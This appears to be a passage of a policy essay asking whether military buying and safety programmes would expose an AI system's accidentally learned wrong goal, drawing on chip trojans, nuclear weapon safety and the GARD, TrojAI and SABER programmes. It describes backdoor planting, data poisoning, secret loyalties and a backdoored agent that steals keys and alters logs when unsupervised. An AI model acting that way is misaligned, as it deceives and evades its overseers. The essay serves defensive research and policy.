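The team found 37 of the 40 changes. All three misses were on the newest chip. Only about one alarm in 52 on that chip was real, but a person could still check a few hundred alarms by hand. In 2005, the Defense Science Board expected far worse results from reverse engineering. But inspection destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample. If a saboteur altered the design file or the factory's master pattern, every chip would carry the change and one inspection might be enough. If only 1% of the chips were altered, inspecting ten would catch an altered one less than 10% of the time.

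Puschner and colleagues thought that cleaner images might have revealed the changes they missed. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed the same images with a better method and found every change. However, Puschner's team had picked replacement cells at random, and a skilled attacker would pick a cell that looks like the original. On the 28 nm chip, Dorschel and colleagues found five pairs of cells that do different things but that their method could not tell apart, a problem that sharper images of the same kind would not solve. Several pairs consisted of a cell that passes a signal on and one that reverses it.

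Researchers designed a trojan for an open processor by replacing only a few cells with look-alikes, two in a 28 nm version and three in a 65 nm version. The swaps made the processor's security check always pass, so any program could read protected memory, including passwords and encryption keys. The wiring stayed the same, and the replacement cells were practically indistinguishable from the originals in microscope images. The researchers did not manufacture the chips, but they had images of nearly all the cells involved.

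This trojan has no trigger, however, so an ordinary program could read protected memory, and a tester who checked for that would notice. Dorschel and colleagues say that a triggered version would need many more altered cells. A rare trigger would therefore hide a trojan from functional tests but make it easier to find under a microscope. Using both kinds of check makes a trojan harder to hide than using either alone.

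When Dorschel and colleagues barred the nine confusable cell types from the 28 nm design, the chip grew by only 0.013% and its power use rose by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert one of the barred cells, but it would no longer resemble any cell that belonged in the design. The Defense Science Board had asked for research along these lines in 2005, under the name "design for trust evaluation".

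### No confirmed trojan in a weapon

Nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a hardware trojan in an American weapon. In *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Hardware Trojans*, Paar (2022) said there were no true trojans in the wild, only examples from academic research. More recent public work also relies on staged attacks. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), for instance, three experts tried to insert trojans into chip layouts while 23 designers in four teams tried to make the layouts harder to alter.

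If the public record is complete, the Pentagon paid for two decades to guard against chip tampering that had never visibly harmed it. This counts against the simplest reading of the Patriot cases, that armed forces act only after people die. It also shows that officials can accept a theoretical argument that someone could tamper with chips, that tests would not reveal it, and that the damage could be enormous.

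The spending may have been a response to a failure that was kept secret. An intelligence agency that found a trojan would have strong reasons to keep quiet, since publicity would tell the enemy what the agency could detect. The board's advisers included people from the CIA and the NSA, who may have known of cases that an unclassified report could not mention.

Spending on tampered chips doesn't distinguish well between the incentive argument and its critics' view. The critics also expect the military to spend on enemy threats, and tampered chips are a clear example even without a known attack. The chip programmes show that officials will fund defences before a failure if they can name a plausible enemy. They don't show that the Pentagon would pay as readily to address a fault that nobody intended, such as AI misalignment. Nuclear weapon safety is a better precedent for that.

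### A learned goal has no blueprint

People defending against tampered chips had an enemy to blame, a design to compare the chips against and a supply chain to control. When an AI system develops a wrong goal in ordinary training, its developers may have no equivalent of any of these.

The threat of tampered chips was easy to explain because it involved an enemy. The Defense Science Board could point to factories moving to countries that might one day be hostile, and it asked intelligence agencies to find out which adversaries could tamper with chips and how to deter them. An official who wants money to look for goals that an AI system acquired by accident in training has no adversary to name or deter, and has to explain how training could produce such goals. Danzig's complaint that the military gives far more attention to hostile acts than to accidents suggests that this would be a harder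 case to make.

The lack of a design is the more serious difference, because all the detection methods above depend on one. DARPA could count any change as suspicious, and Puschner and colleagues could search for differences between a chip and its design file, because the design specified where every cell should be. Developers have no such specification for a network's parameters. If they train the same network twice from different random starting points, almost every parameter will differ, even if both versions behave well. A difference between two networks is therefore poor evidence that either has the wrong goal.

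Developers have some partial substitutes. They can compare a fine-tuned model with the original model, which may show what the extra training did. But fine-tuning is supposed to change the model, and the original may already have had the wrong goal. Developers can also write down the goal they intended and check the system's behaviour against it, but this is a form of testing, which a system with a latent goal can pass.

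Comparing a chip with its design file cannot reveal a trojan that was already in the design. Dorschel and colleagues assume that the finished design is clean, which excludes dishonest employees, compromised design software and malicious components bought from other firms. A neural network with a wrong goal is more like a chip with a trojan in its design than a chip altered at the foundry, because every deployed copy matches what the developer meant to ship.

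Controlling the supply chain helps less with AI than with chips, for a similar reason. Because inspection could miss tampering, the Trusted Foundry program vetted the people who made the chips. But an American company with fully cleared staff could train the radar-hunting drone on the same flawed range as a foreign company, and the drone could learn the same wrong goal. Accreditation might still help if it required developers to keep records of their training data, which an investigator could search for coincidences that might have taught the drone that goal.

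In other respects, AI is easier to check than a chip. Reading a network's parameters does not destroy it, every copy is identical, and a developer can retrain a faulty model but cannot rewire a finished chip. A buyer who could reliably recognise a wrong goal could check a whole fleet by examining one file. But nobody has a reliable way to do this, whereas the chip inspectors already knew what a correct chip looked like.

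Defenders of the analogy with tampered chips can reply that some AI goals are planted. An enemy could doctor training data or bribe an employee, and armed forces could try to deter the culprit and guard the supply chain. The chip precedent suggests that they would pay to look for such tampering, and they have funded research on backdoors in AI models. A clean copy of the model may even serve the purpose that the original design serves for a chip. If the enemy alters the model after the developer has finished it, comparing the delivered file with the clean copy will reveal the change. This check doesn't work if the enemy poisons the training data, because no clean copy exists.

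Tools funded out of fear of sabotage could also help with accidental goals, depending on what they look for. Because DARPA counted any change to a chip, a method developed for TRUST could flag a manufacturing error as readily as a trojan. Similarly, a tool that could identify an AI system's goal would work whether the goal was planted or accidental. But a tool that searched for signs of tampering, such as doctored photographs in the training data, would find nothing wrong with the radar-hunting drone, whose goal was accidental.

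## Safety design for nuclear weapons

Officials who wanted money to protect nuclear weapons from fires and plane crashes could not point to an enemy as the cause of the danger. They worried about faults that came from ordinary engineering and, like latent misalignment, would appear only in conditions nobody had planned for.

Engineers use the phrase "always/never" to mean that a nuclear weapon must always work when the president orders its use and must never detonate otherwise. The two demands conflict because every lock or safety switch is one more part that can fail and leave the weapon a dud. Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control* (2013), a history of American nuclear accidents, describes a safety mechanism that left officials with almost no confidence in the W-47, a submarine missile warhead. After four years of failed repairs, the Navy had to replace every one, so officers who distrusted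 safety devices had some reason to do so.

### Three crashes

In January 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two four-megaton hydrogen bombs. The National Security Archive (2022) has published reports on the crash from Sandia, the civilian laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons. As the aircraft broke up, it pulled the cords that normally start a bomb's arming sequence. One bomb's parachute opened, its battery came on, and it went through the rest of the normal sequence, but its arm/safe switch was still set to safe. Vermont Public's *Document Sheds New Light On The Time The U.S. Almost Nuked Itself* (2013) quotes a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, a safety supervisor at Sandia, who wrote that "one simple, dynamo-technology, low voltage switch" had prevented a catastrophe. Charlie Burks, another Sandia engineer, later spoke of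 thirty-odd incidents in which a switch of this kind had operated by accident.

The record could also reassure people, since the switch at Goldsboro had worked. Schlosser reports that the weapons laboratories saw little need for new safety devices while the existing ones kept working in accidents. By the late 1960s, accidents had exposed 23 weapons directly to fire, and none had detonated. But by the rule used for the drone's clean trials, this shows with 95% confidence only that the chance of a detonation in each fire is below about 12%.

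In January 1966, a B-52 collided with another aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and the conventional explosive in two of its four bombs went off, scattering plutonium over a village. In January 1968, another B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, an American air base in Greenland. The explosive in all four of its bombs detonated, and crews spent four months removing contaminated ice and debris. The Air Force then stopped flying nuclear-armed bombers on airborne alert. According to Donnell's *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* (2011), no accident involving an American nuclear weapon has caused a nuclear explosion.

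### A one-in-a-million chance of what?

Before 1968, the military typically required that the chance of a premature detonation be no more than one in a million. Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's liaison committee with the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, saw that this number had no unit. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, an insider's history, recounts Walske's arithmetic. If the limit applied to each weapon, and the country had about 10,000 weapons, the national risk was

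10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 1/100,

which no politician could accept. In March 1968 Walske set separate limits for the period before launch. In normal storage and operation, the chance of a premature detonation could be at most one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime, which brings the national figure down to 1 in 100,000. In an accident, it could be at most one in a million for each weapon involved.

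Walske defined normal conditions as those in which a weapon must stay fully reliable, and abnormal conditions as those in which nobody expects it to. A buyer who cared only about reliability would have no reason to test a bomb in a burning aircraft, because nobody needs the bomb to work afterwards. The accident limit therefore covered conditions that reliability testing alone would leave out.

Another rule, one-point safety, concerned the nuclear design itself. In a typical bomb, a shell of conventional explosive surrounds the plutonium and has to go off at many points at once to compress it properly. A crash or a bullet would probably set off the explosive at only one point. The rule required that the chance of a nuclear yield greater than four pounds of TNT in that case be no more than one in a million. Designers had to achieve this through the shape and materials of the nuclear parts,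 without relying on a safety device.

When the Pentagon adopted the new limits on premature detonation, Walske wrote that he did not expect them to add to the time or cost of developing weapons.

### Making a bomb fail safely

Testers would need about three million accidents without a detonation to show by trials alone that a bomb met the accident limit. Contractors had instead used fault trees, diagrams of how component failures could combine to cause a disaster, and had often calculated odds of one in ten billion or lower. Stevens, who led Sandia's new nuclear safety department from 1968, distrusted these figures because nobody had accident data to support them. His staff analysed the circuit of an imaginary electric stove, with switches much like those in early nuclear weapons, and found far too many possible failure paths to check.

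The problem looked worse after Sandia experimented on materials and found that the plastic around circuit boards can char in a fire and begin to conduct electricity, so current can flow where the circuit diagram shows no connection. A heavy current did similar damage to a board from the W72, a weapon that had just finished development. Sandia urged the government to halt production, recall the five or so units already built and add fuses. If the incentive argument is right, buyers will sometimes delay a finished weapon in this way, although here the request came from the laboratory that had designed it.

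Stevens and his colleagues stopped trying to predict everything a damaged circuit might do. They wanted a design whose behaviour in a fire they could predict from well-understood physics, and they wanted to invite sceptics to prove those predictions wrong. By 1972 Sandia had a system with the parts that fire the detonators behind a barrier. Electrical power could get through only at openings covered by devices called strong links.

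Suppose a bomber carrying such a bomb catches fire on a runway. Melting wires may send stray current towards the bomb, but both strong links block it. One lets power through only after receiving a coded signal from the crew, which stray current is very unlikely to imitate. Some earlier safety devices needed only a steady 28 volts. The other strong link responds only to the motion of a real flight, such as the right trajectory or spin. The bomb also has a weak link, which is a part it needs in order to detonate, such as a capacitor. Engineers design the weak link to break permanently at a lower temperature than the strong links can survive, so if the fire grows hot enough to destroy the strong links, the bomb will already be unable to detonate.

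Sandia National Laboratories says the accidents of the 1950s and 1960s prompted the use of strong and weak links. The first weapon with the full system, the B61-5 bomb, entered service in 1977.

The House Armed Services Committee's *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), written by a panel of experts under the physicist Sidney Drell, explains how this design meets Walske's accident limit. Analysis and tests give confidence that a single strong link will fail in fewer than one accident in a thousand. If two links fail independently, the chance that both fail is

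1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1/1,000,000.

Testers could support the figure for one link with about 3,000 trials without a failure, a thousandth of the number needed to test the final figure directly. But multiplying the links' failure rates is valid only if the links fail independently. If one accident in 10,000 defeated both links in the same way, the true risk would be about 100 times the limit. A second drone with the same learned goal adds little reliability for the same reason. Designers therefore have good reason to make the links respond to different things and to back them up with a weak link. Even so, the panel thought it "physically impossible to confirm quantitatively" that a weapon met such limits in every contingency. It recommended that red teams with no members from the weapon's development team look for dangers the designers had overlooked.

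### Sixteen years of argument

Even at Sandia, reliability received far more attention than safety in the 1960s. Tom Brumleve, an engineer at its California site, wrote a memo called "Let's Get Serious About Nuclear Safety", which compared the large staff assessing reliability with the small one assessing safety. Managers withdrew the memo and kept a single copy on file. Brumleve's manager, Bob Peurifoy, refused to approve a later version, but Jack Howard, a vice president, circulated it to selected reviewers. In February 1968, Howard held what Stevens believes was Sandia's first management review of nuclear safety. When Stevens set up the group that would develop the new approach, he wanted a technical staff of only six.

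Acting on the search cost far more than the search itself. Peurifoy became Sandia's director of weapon development in 1973, read the accident reports and was alarmed. He proposed fitting the new system to older bombs that aircraft carried on alert. In February 1974 the responses of Sandia's senior managers ranged from indifference to open opposition. Opponents argued that a refit would imply that Sandia had made mistakes, that new weapons would eventually replace the old ones, and that the money would be better spent on research. Their first argument resembles D in the earlier model, the loss an office suffers by finding a fault in its own work.

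Peurifoy's superior, Glenn Fowler, nevertheless put the concerns in a letter that November to the official in charge of military applications at the government's nuclear agency. He recommended refitting or retiring several types of air-delivered weapon. According to Stevens, the government mostly stalled with detailed safety studies. When Sandia showed burned circuit boards to two senior officials, one from the Pentagon and one from the nuclear agency, they reacted so angrily that Stevens thought their comments "defied reason".

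Opponents of the safety changes also had better arguments. Schlosser cites a White House budget office estimate of $360 million to refit the two most common Air Force bombs, and officers worried that the money would come out of new weapons. Ending airborne alert had already removed one major source of crashes. The Drell panel found that no accident since 1968 had scattered plutonium, and it praised the services for their care with deployed weapons.

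Luck also helped in September 1980, when a B-52 loaded with nuclear missiles burned on the ground at Grand Forks, North Dakota, and the wind blew the flames away from the missiles. According to Schlosser, a refit of one older bomb, the Mark 28, began in 1984 and stopped a year later when the money ran out. The National Security Archive (2014) reports that a 1986 Sandia study concluded that the United States could not claim to take every possible action to keep combat-ready weapons safe.

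At the start of 1990, 22 years after Walske set the limits, only 52% of American nuclear weapons had the new system. The others did not meet the government's safety criteria, including the warhead of the SRAM-A, a short-range missile that bombers still carried on alert although people had raised concerns about it since 1974. A review for the Energy Department had warned in 1988 that attention to safety had waned. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the laboratory directors testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published the story. In June 1990 Dick Cheney, the secretary of defense, took the missiles off the alert bombers, and made the ban permanent that December.

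The panel also found a flaw in how the services reviewed safety. The service that would use a weapon always chaired the two existing groups that examined its safety. Most of their members usually reported to that service, so criticism could damage their careers. The panel wanted advocates of a weapon to have to prove that it was safe, instead of relying on a lack of evidence that it was dangerous.

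### Why new weapons were safer than old ones

The very high stakes probably explain why anyone set a limit of one in a million at all, but they were about as high in 1974 as in 1990, so they cannot explain the timing. They also did not always outweigh performance. In 1983 officials chose a conventional explosive for the W88, a submarine missile warhead, although an alternative was much less likely to detonate in a crash or fire. The safer explosive was heavier for the same energy, so using it would have meant giving up perhaps 10% of the missile's range, one of its eight warheads, or some of each warhead's power. Officials also judged the safety gain minor because the missiles spent their time at sea or at isolated bases.

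Accidents mattered because they gave evidence of the fault before the worst outcome occurred. Goldsboro showed that little had prevented a nuclear explosion, and the later crashes showed that a bomb could contaminate a village even without a nuclear explosion. This case is more hopeful than Dhahran, where the wider search came only after the deaths, but it is of limited use as a guide to faults that give no warning.

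Comparing new and old weapons is most informative, because the technology, the laboratory and the stakes were the same. Schlosser writes that Peurifoy refused to sign the release of any new bomb or warhead without the safety devices, and none could enter the stockpile without his signature. New designs soon had the devices. Peurifoy had no such power over weapons that the services already held, and some of those went without them until 1990. Independent authority therefore seems to have made a large difference, though money did too. Adding a device to a new design is cheaper than recalling thousands of finished weapons, and the civilian nuclear agency paid for the weapons' development. Peurifoy noted that the Air Force supported new safety devices as long as they required no changes to its aircraft, no extra work for crews and no Air Force money.

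Military AI only partly meets these conditions. A misaligned system that helped to interpret warnings of a nuclear attack would carry stakes comparable to those of a bomb, but a supply planner or a radar-hunting drone would not. The break-ins by OpenAI's agents in 2026 were visible warnings about general-purpose models, but those agents were not weapons. Outside evaluators such as METR and the UK AI Security Institute have some of Sandia's independence, but they cannot block a model's use by refusing to sign off on it, and they know the models less well than Sandia knew its bombs.

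A capacitor that fails at a certain temperature in a laboratory furnace will fail at about the same temperature on a burning runway, so Sandia could learn how weapons would behave in accidents by destroying hardware in tests. A language model that recognises a test, however, may behave differently in service. Developers also have no well-understood property, comparable to a melting point, from which to predict how a model's learned goals will affect its behaviour under new conditions.

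Designers of AI weapons can still borrow the idea of a barrier. A switch that only a person can close, and that the software cannot bypass, would keep an AI system from firing a weapon whatever its goal was. But the barrier protects people only until someone closes the switch. Walske's limits reflected this by raising the permitted chance of a warhead detonating before its final arming signal to one in 10,000 once it had been launched. The radar-hunting drone would do its damage at that stage, after its operators had deliberately armed and released it.

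## Defence research on adversarial attacks and planted triggers

A barrier can limit the harm from a wrong goal, but it does not reveal the goal. Since 2019, American defence and intelligence agencies have funded research on finding hidden faults in trained models, nearly all of it on faults that an enemy causes. If the same methods also exposed goals that nobody planted, armed forces could find latent misalignment without setting out to look for it.

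### The worst small change

An adversarial attack alters an input so that a model gets it wrong. When it launched its main programme on the subject, DARPA (2019) gave the example of a stop sign with visual alterations that would not confuse a person. A self-driving car's software read the sign as a 45 mph speed limit. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers search for the most damaging small change to each training example and then adjust the model to resist it:

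minimise over θ: average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

Here x is an input (such as a photograph of a stop sign), y is the right answer, and f is the model with parameters θ. The change δ can be no larger than ε, and L measures the error. The inner step finds the change that causes the largest error, and the outer step adjusts the parameters to keep this worst error small on average. A model with a small worst-case error is adversarially robust.

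Now let x be the signals from a hostile radar, let y be "attack", and let δ be interference that an enemy might add. The radar-hunting drone's two possible goals lead to the same result:

- Intended goal (attack the enemy's radar): attacks on x + δ for every δ up to ε.
- Learned goal (attack whichever radar is transmitting): attacks on x + δ for every δ up to ε.

The worst-case error is zero in both cases, so a drone with the wrong goal gets a perfect score. Raising ε would not help, because the formula compares every altered input with the same right answer. To expose the drone's goal, testers need to make a change that also changes the right answer, such as replacing the hostile radar with an allied one. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agent's goal for the same reason.

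The stated aim of DARPA's programme Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD) was to protect models from being deceived. DARPA's *GARD* page uses "deceive" for what altered inputs do to a classifier. Scheming, in which a model deceives its operators, is a different problem, as is a model with the wrong goal.

Intel (2020) described its joint GARD project with Georgia Tech as a four-year, multimillion-dollar effort. GARD researchers compared their defences on a shared testbed called Armory, which DARPA (2021) said would let them try known attacks and vary the scenarios. This is a sensible way to find out which defence works best, but the tests can only reveal weaknesses to the kinds of attack that someone has included. DefenseScoop (2024) reported that DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's AI office and that GARD was due to wind down in fiscal 2024.

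### Searching for a planted trigger

Backdoors need a different kind of search, because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. Take the classifier from earlier that labels any vehicle with a certain painted mark as a civilian ambulance. A tester who has never seen the mark can still reason that no small patch should turn nearly every vehicle into an ambulance. In trigger inversion, the tester therefore has a computer look for such a patch:

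minimise over m and t: average of L(f(x with pattern t over area m), "ambulance") + λ × (size of m)

The first term is small when the patch makes the model answer "ambulance". The second term penalises large patches, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The tester repeats the search for every label. If the patch for "ambulance" is far smaller than those for "tank" and "lorry", the model probably has a backdoor.

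The main alternative is weight analysis, which doesn't require running the model. Researchers collect many models known to be clean or tampered with and look for statistical differences between the two groups' parameters. They then check a new model for the same signs.

Trigger inversion works best if the trigger is compact, affects most inputs and produces behaviour the tester can recognise as wrong. Weight analysis needs suitable models for comparison, and it can detect tampering only if the altered parameters stand out from the rest.

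Most of these assumptions fail for the radar-hunting drone. "An allied radar is transmitting nearby" describes a situation, which could involve many radars, signals and positions, so there may be no compact pattern to find. The drone also attacks a transmitting radar on a successful mission, so a search for inputs that cause an attack would mostly turn up legitimate targets. Comparing the drone with others would not help if they had all trained on the same range, because the supposedly clean models would have the wrong goal too.

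### What TrojAI found

The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, tested both approaches in a programme called TrojAI. It announced the programme in February 2019, started it in 2020 and extended it in 2022 to cover removing backdoors as well as detecting them. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes a buyer who has outsourced the training of a model and must decide whether to trust the trained model.

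The test team, led by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), built 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models' tasks ranged from classifying images to spotting malicious software. Research teams submitted detection programs, and NIST ran them on models the teams had not seen. Trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially on larger models, while weight analysis was faster and did best on small ones. Detectors did not transfer easily from one kind of AI to another, and teams often tuned them to a particular round of the contest.

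The results on language models show how much a detector's score can depend on the choice of test cases. In a 2024 round, the best detectors from four teams all scored a perfect 1.0 on ROC-AUC, a measure on which 0.5 is no better than guessing. The test set had only 12 models, and NIST had included a backdoored model only if each of its triggers worked more than 95% of the time. When researchers then tried the four detectors on backdoored models with less reliable triggers, the results varied widely, and in the worst case a detector did little better than chance. An earlier round on question-answering models was more encouraging, because less reliable triggers lowered scores by a median of less than 0.05.

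This matters for goals that nobody planted, because an attacker has a reason to make a trigger reliable, while ordinary training isn't designed to do so. When an allied radar is transmitting nearby, the drone attacks it only half the time. NIST would have excluded a backdoor that unreliable from the language-model round.

TrojAI's researchers also came across accidental faults. Models often learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and some of these shortcuts behaved much like planted triggers. Reese and colleagues call them "natural trojans" and say that some of the programme's methods can help find and fix safety flaws. This is good evidence that tools for finding sabotage can also find accidental faults.

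But the contest gave teams a reason to ignore natural trojans, because it counted a model with one as clean and treated flagging it as a false alarm. Teams built filters to remove false alarms, many of which came from ordinary classification errors. DARPA's TRUST programme could treat any change to a chip as suspicious, but TrojAI's detectors had to separate malicious faults from innocent ones. A buyer worried about the drone is mainly concerned with the innocent faults.

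The programme also ended before it reached the problems closest to scheming. Its original aim was to detect models that somebody had deliberately altered. The final report lists "treacherous turn" behaviour, in which a system cooperates until it can safely stop, as a subject for future research. It also describes other researchers' experiment with a backdoored agent that first checked whether a person was supervising it. One clue was a command-line setting that let it act without asking the user for confirmation. If it concluded that nobody was watching, it could steal private keys and alter the logs. The trigger here is an opportunity to act unsupervised, so searching for a suspicious phrase or patch would be of little use.

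Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods have become obsolete and computationally infeasible for large language models, because the models accept so many possible inputs and new triggers can be so subtle. Even after finding a backdoor, no one can yet guarantee to remove it.

### Attacking vehicles and drones in the field

DARPA's next programme moved from the laboratory to the field. Bastian (2025), the army officer who manages it, told possible contractors in a presentation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, that operational AI red-teaming did not exist. Bastian added that the Pentagon had no testing grounds for such teams and no proper guidelines for certifying them. SABER is supposed to fill this gap with a red team that attacks AI systems using physical objects, hacking, electronic warfare and altered inputs.

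The 24-month plan has two exercises of nine months each. In the first, the red team tries to slow down a self-driving ground vehicle. In the second, it tries to make an autonomous drone fail at reconnaissance or strike missions. DARPA measures the team's effectiveness as

R = 1 / (a × P + b × T + c × C),

where T and C are the time and cost of producing an attack, both scaled to be comparable, and the weights a, b and c add up to one. For the ground vehicle, P is its average speed under attack divided by its average speed without one. If the red team cuts the speed from 20 to 8 kilometres an hour, P is 0.4. The aim is to raise R by 40% between the first and last experiments of each exercise.

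A wrong goal that doesn't affect speed doesn't affect P either. If the vehicle had learned to follow tyre tracks instead of heading for its destination, and the tracks on the course led to the destination, it would score well with or without an attack. The red team would have no reason to investigate unless it could use the tracks to misdirect the vehicle.

That exception matters because an enemy can cause many of the conditions that expose a wrong goal. A red team that tested the radar-hunting drone with a decoy transmitter near friendly forces could learn about the drone's goal while looking for vulnerabilities to electronic warfare. Of the programmes described here, SABER has the test design most likely to expose such a goal by accident. It would be less likely to reveal a goal that shows up when friendly forces do something an enemy can't imitate, or when an operator stops paying attention.

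SABER also leaves out the models most capable of scheming. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) excludes language models and other foundation models, and limits the exercises to systems for tasks such as object recognition. Improving defences is also out of scope, although the red team will share its findings with the systems' operators. Finding ways to attack an enemy's AI drones is in scope, so the military has a reason to fund SABER apart from making its own weapons safer.

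DARPA's *SABER* page acknowledges that AI can fail without an enemy, and says that a significant amount of earlier work dealt with performance that degrades naturally when conditions differ from the training data. But the page describes this distribution shift as a cause of poor performance, and the programme's aims don't mention goals or misalignment.

Two other efforts focus less on enemies. DARPA's AI Quantified programme (AIQ), which dates from 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what AI systems can do. Such guarantees would be valuable to a buyer worried about reliability, but a proof of what the drone can do would not show which goal it has. The Pentagon's AI office has also invited outsiders to red-team chatbots for military medicine, looking for vulnerabilities and bias. Neither effort's stated purpose is to find a goal that a model acquired by accident.

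### Why the demand might carry over

A buyer who fears sabotage may still pay for tools that work on any hidden goal. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a report from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, makes the fullest case for spending more on defending against sabotage. It distinguishes attacks that degrade a model from attacks that make it serve the attacker. The second group includes political bias, backdoors and "secret loyalties", where a model works towards an attacker's interests in many situations without a specific trigger.

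The report's case for urgency rests partly on how little effort some attacks take. It cites an experiment in which 250 malicious documents planted a backdoor in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Banerjee and Aarne then consider a filter that catches 99.9% of poisoned text. At about 1,150 tokens (word fragments) each, 250 documents contain roughly 287,000 tokens, so the attacker would have to supply a thousand times as much, or 287 million tokens, to get the same amount through. That is still only 0.00029% of a training set of 100 trillion tokens.

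Of the sabotage threats, secret loyalties most closely resemble misalignment. Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies them by what activates them and what the model then does. Activation ranges from a narrow trigger chosen by the attacker to circumstances that the model continually assesses for itself. The response ranges from a single preset action to whatever the model judges useful. A secretly loyal model at the far end of both scales would behave much like a scheming one, and an auditor would have to work out what it was trying to achieve, regardless of where the goal came from.

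Banerjee and Aarne think that current models cannot scheme for an attacker but may soon be able to. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper, reports that researchers can already train open models to have simple secret loyalties that auditors miss when they see only the models' outputs. Earlier experiments, such as *Sleeper Agents* and the auditing games, showed that planted behaviour can be hard to find from the outside.

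Several of the methods that Banerjee and Aarne recommend would help with accidental goals. One is interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. TrojAI's researchers trained simple probes to recognise from a language model's internal activity when a backdoor was active. Averaged over the best probe for each backdoor, the ROC-AUC was 0.935. The researchers had to train the probes on inputs containing the trigger, so this method could not have discovered an unknown trigger. But if a single incident revealed the drone's problem with allied radars, a similar probe might warn the operators of every other drone before the problem recurred.

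AI control may carry over best because it assumes that nobody can be sure a model is trustworthy. Its methods include monitoring what the model does, limiting its access and running it where it can do little damage. If the supply-planning model started storing passwords, a monitor could catch it whether an enemy had planted the goal or training had produced it. CNAS recommends testing such controls by having a red team play a misaligned model. The team would get the model's access, such as the ability to send emails or change code, and try to cause harm without being detected. This avoids waiting for a real model to misbehave, but the team may not think of everything a model would try.

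American policy already supports some of this work. According to CNAS, the Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan recommends investing in fundamental breakthroughs in interpretability, control and robustness, all of which can be studied without assuming an enemy. CNAS wants DARPA, IARPA and the National Science Foundation to use the recommendation to fund alignment research, arguing that competition leads AI companies to spend too little on it.

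### Why an enemy makes a difference

Even if the same tools can detect both planted triggers and unplanned misalignment, defence researchers may not use them to look for both. Banerjee and Aarne define integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized modifications". The radar-hunting drone would meet this definition, because its developers authorised all its training and nobody altered the result. Their report lists misaligned AI as a possible attacker, alongside foreign states, insiders and terrorists, but its example is a misaligned model that tampers with the training of its successor. They give much less attention to a model that has the wrong goal but leaves other models alone.

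The same focus affects which defences a programme would buy. Signed copies of a model, access controls and filters for poisoned documents would not help with the drone, because nobody tampered with its training data and the problem was a missing example.

Some new attacks make this distinction less clear. Banerjee and Aarne describe "inductive backdoors", where neither the trigger nor the resulting behaviour appears in the training data. The model acquires both by generalising from other examples, which is also how it could acquire a wrong goal by accident. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique for detecting these backdoors. Any technique a defence programme developed would have to examine what a model had generalised from its data instead of searching for suspicious text, so it might also detect accidental goals.

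A secret loyalty planted in an AI is easier to search for than a goal that arose by accident. An auditor can start with a short list of people and governments that might want such a loyalty, and stage situations where their interests conflict with the user's. Nobody can make a similar list for accidental goals, because they need not serve anyone's interests. The forum post *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* also argues that secret loyalties are structurally easier to defend against than misaligned AI. An agency could therefore make real progress against sabotage and much less against misalignment.

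The history of these programmes suggests that fear of an enemy can be enough for agencies to fund research before a disaster, as it was with hardware trojans. TrojAI's researchers ran their detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely deployed systems. Banerjee and Aarne point to a smaller case from 2025, when a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator used text in public code repositories to plant a backdoor in DeepSeek R1 that let users bypass the model's safety guardrails. By then IARPA had been funding detection for about five years.

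### What the money buys in 2026

GARD was due to end in fiscal 2024, and IARPA published TrojAI's final report in January 2026. Reese and colleagues say that other DARPA and IARPA programmes aim to continue the work. If SABER has kept to its schedule, its red team has spent 2026 attacking ground vehicles and preparing for or starting attacks on drones. The open defence programmes described here, including SABER and AIQ, are therefore mainly funding simulated enemy attacks and better measurements of capability. Both kinds of work could expose a wrong goal, but the programmes don't fund anyone specifically to look for one.

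In 2026, these agencies were still largely being advised to start research aimed at misalignment. Banerjee and Aarne proposed three new programmes, on detecting subverted models, securing AI infrastructure and controlling untrusted models. In March, CNAS also called for alignment funding, and noted that little research had examined whether military settings make models more likely to misbehave. Most of the experiments on hidden goals described earlier came from AI companies and nonprofits. Classified programmes may be doing more, and general interpretability grants could support work on misalignment without using the term.

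An agency could use the existing contest format to test whether its tools also detect agents that learned the wrong goal without any tampering. TrojAI's collection already included 1,912 reinforcement-learning models. In a similar round, researchers could train half the agents on levels where the coin is always at the end and the other half on levels where the coin moves. Detectors would be scored on how well they identify the agents that learned the wrong goal, without access to either set of levels.

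## What military rules require of autonomous weapons

A programme office might look for hidden goals in an AI system if a rule required it to, even when the office would bear little of the loss they caused. The main American candidate for such a rule is Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which the department issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023.

The Department of Defense's revised *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further help from an operator. The radar-hunting drone fits this definition because an operator who sends it after enemy radars in general has chosen only a type of target, which the directive does not count as selecting targets. The drone is therefore a useful test case for whether following the directive would lead anyone to discover the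 drone's wrong goal.

### An outcome with any cause

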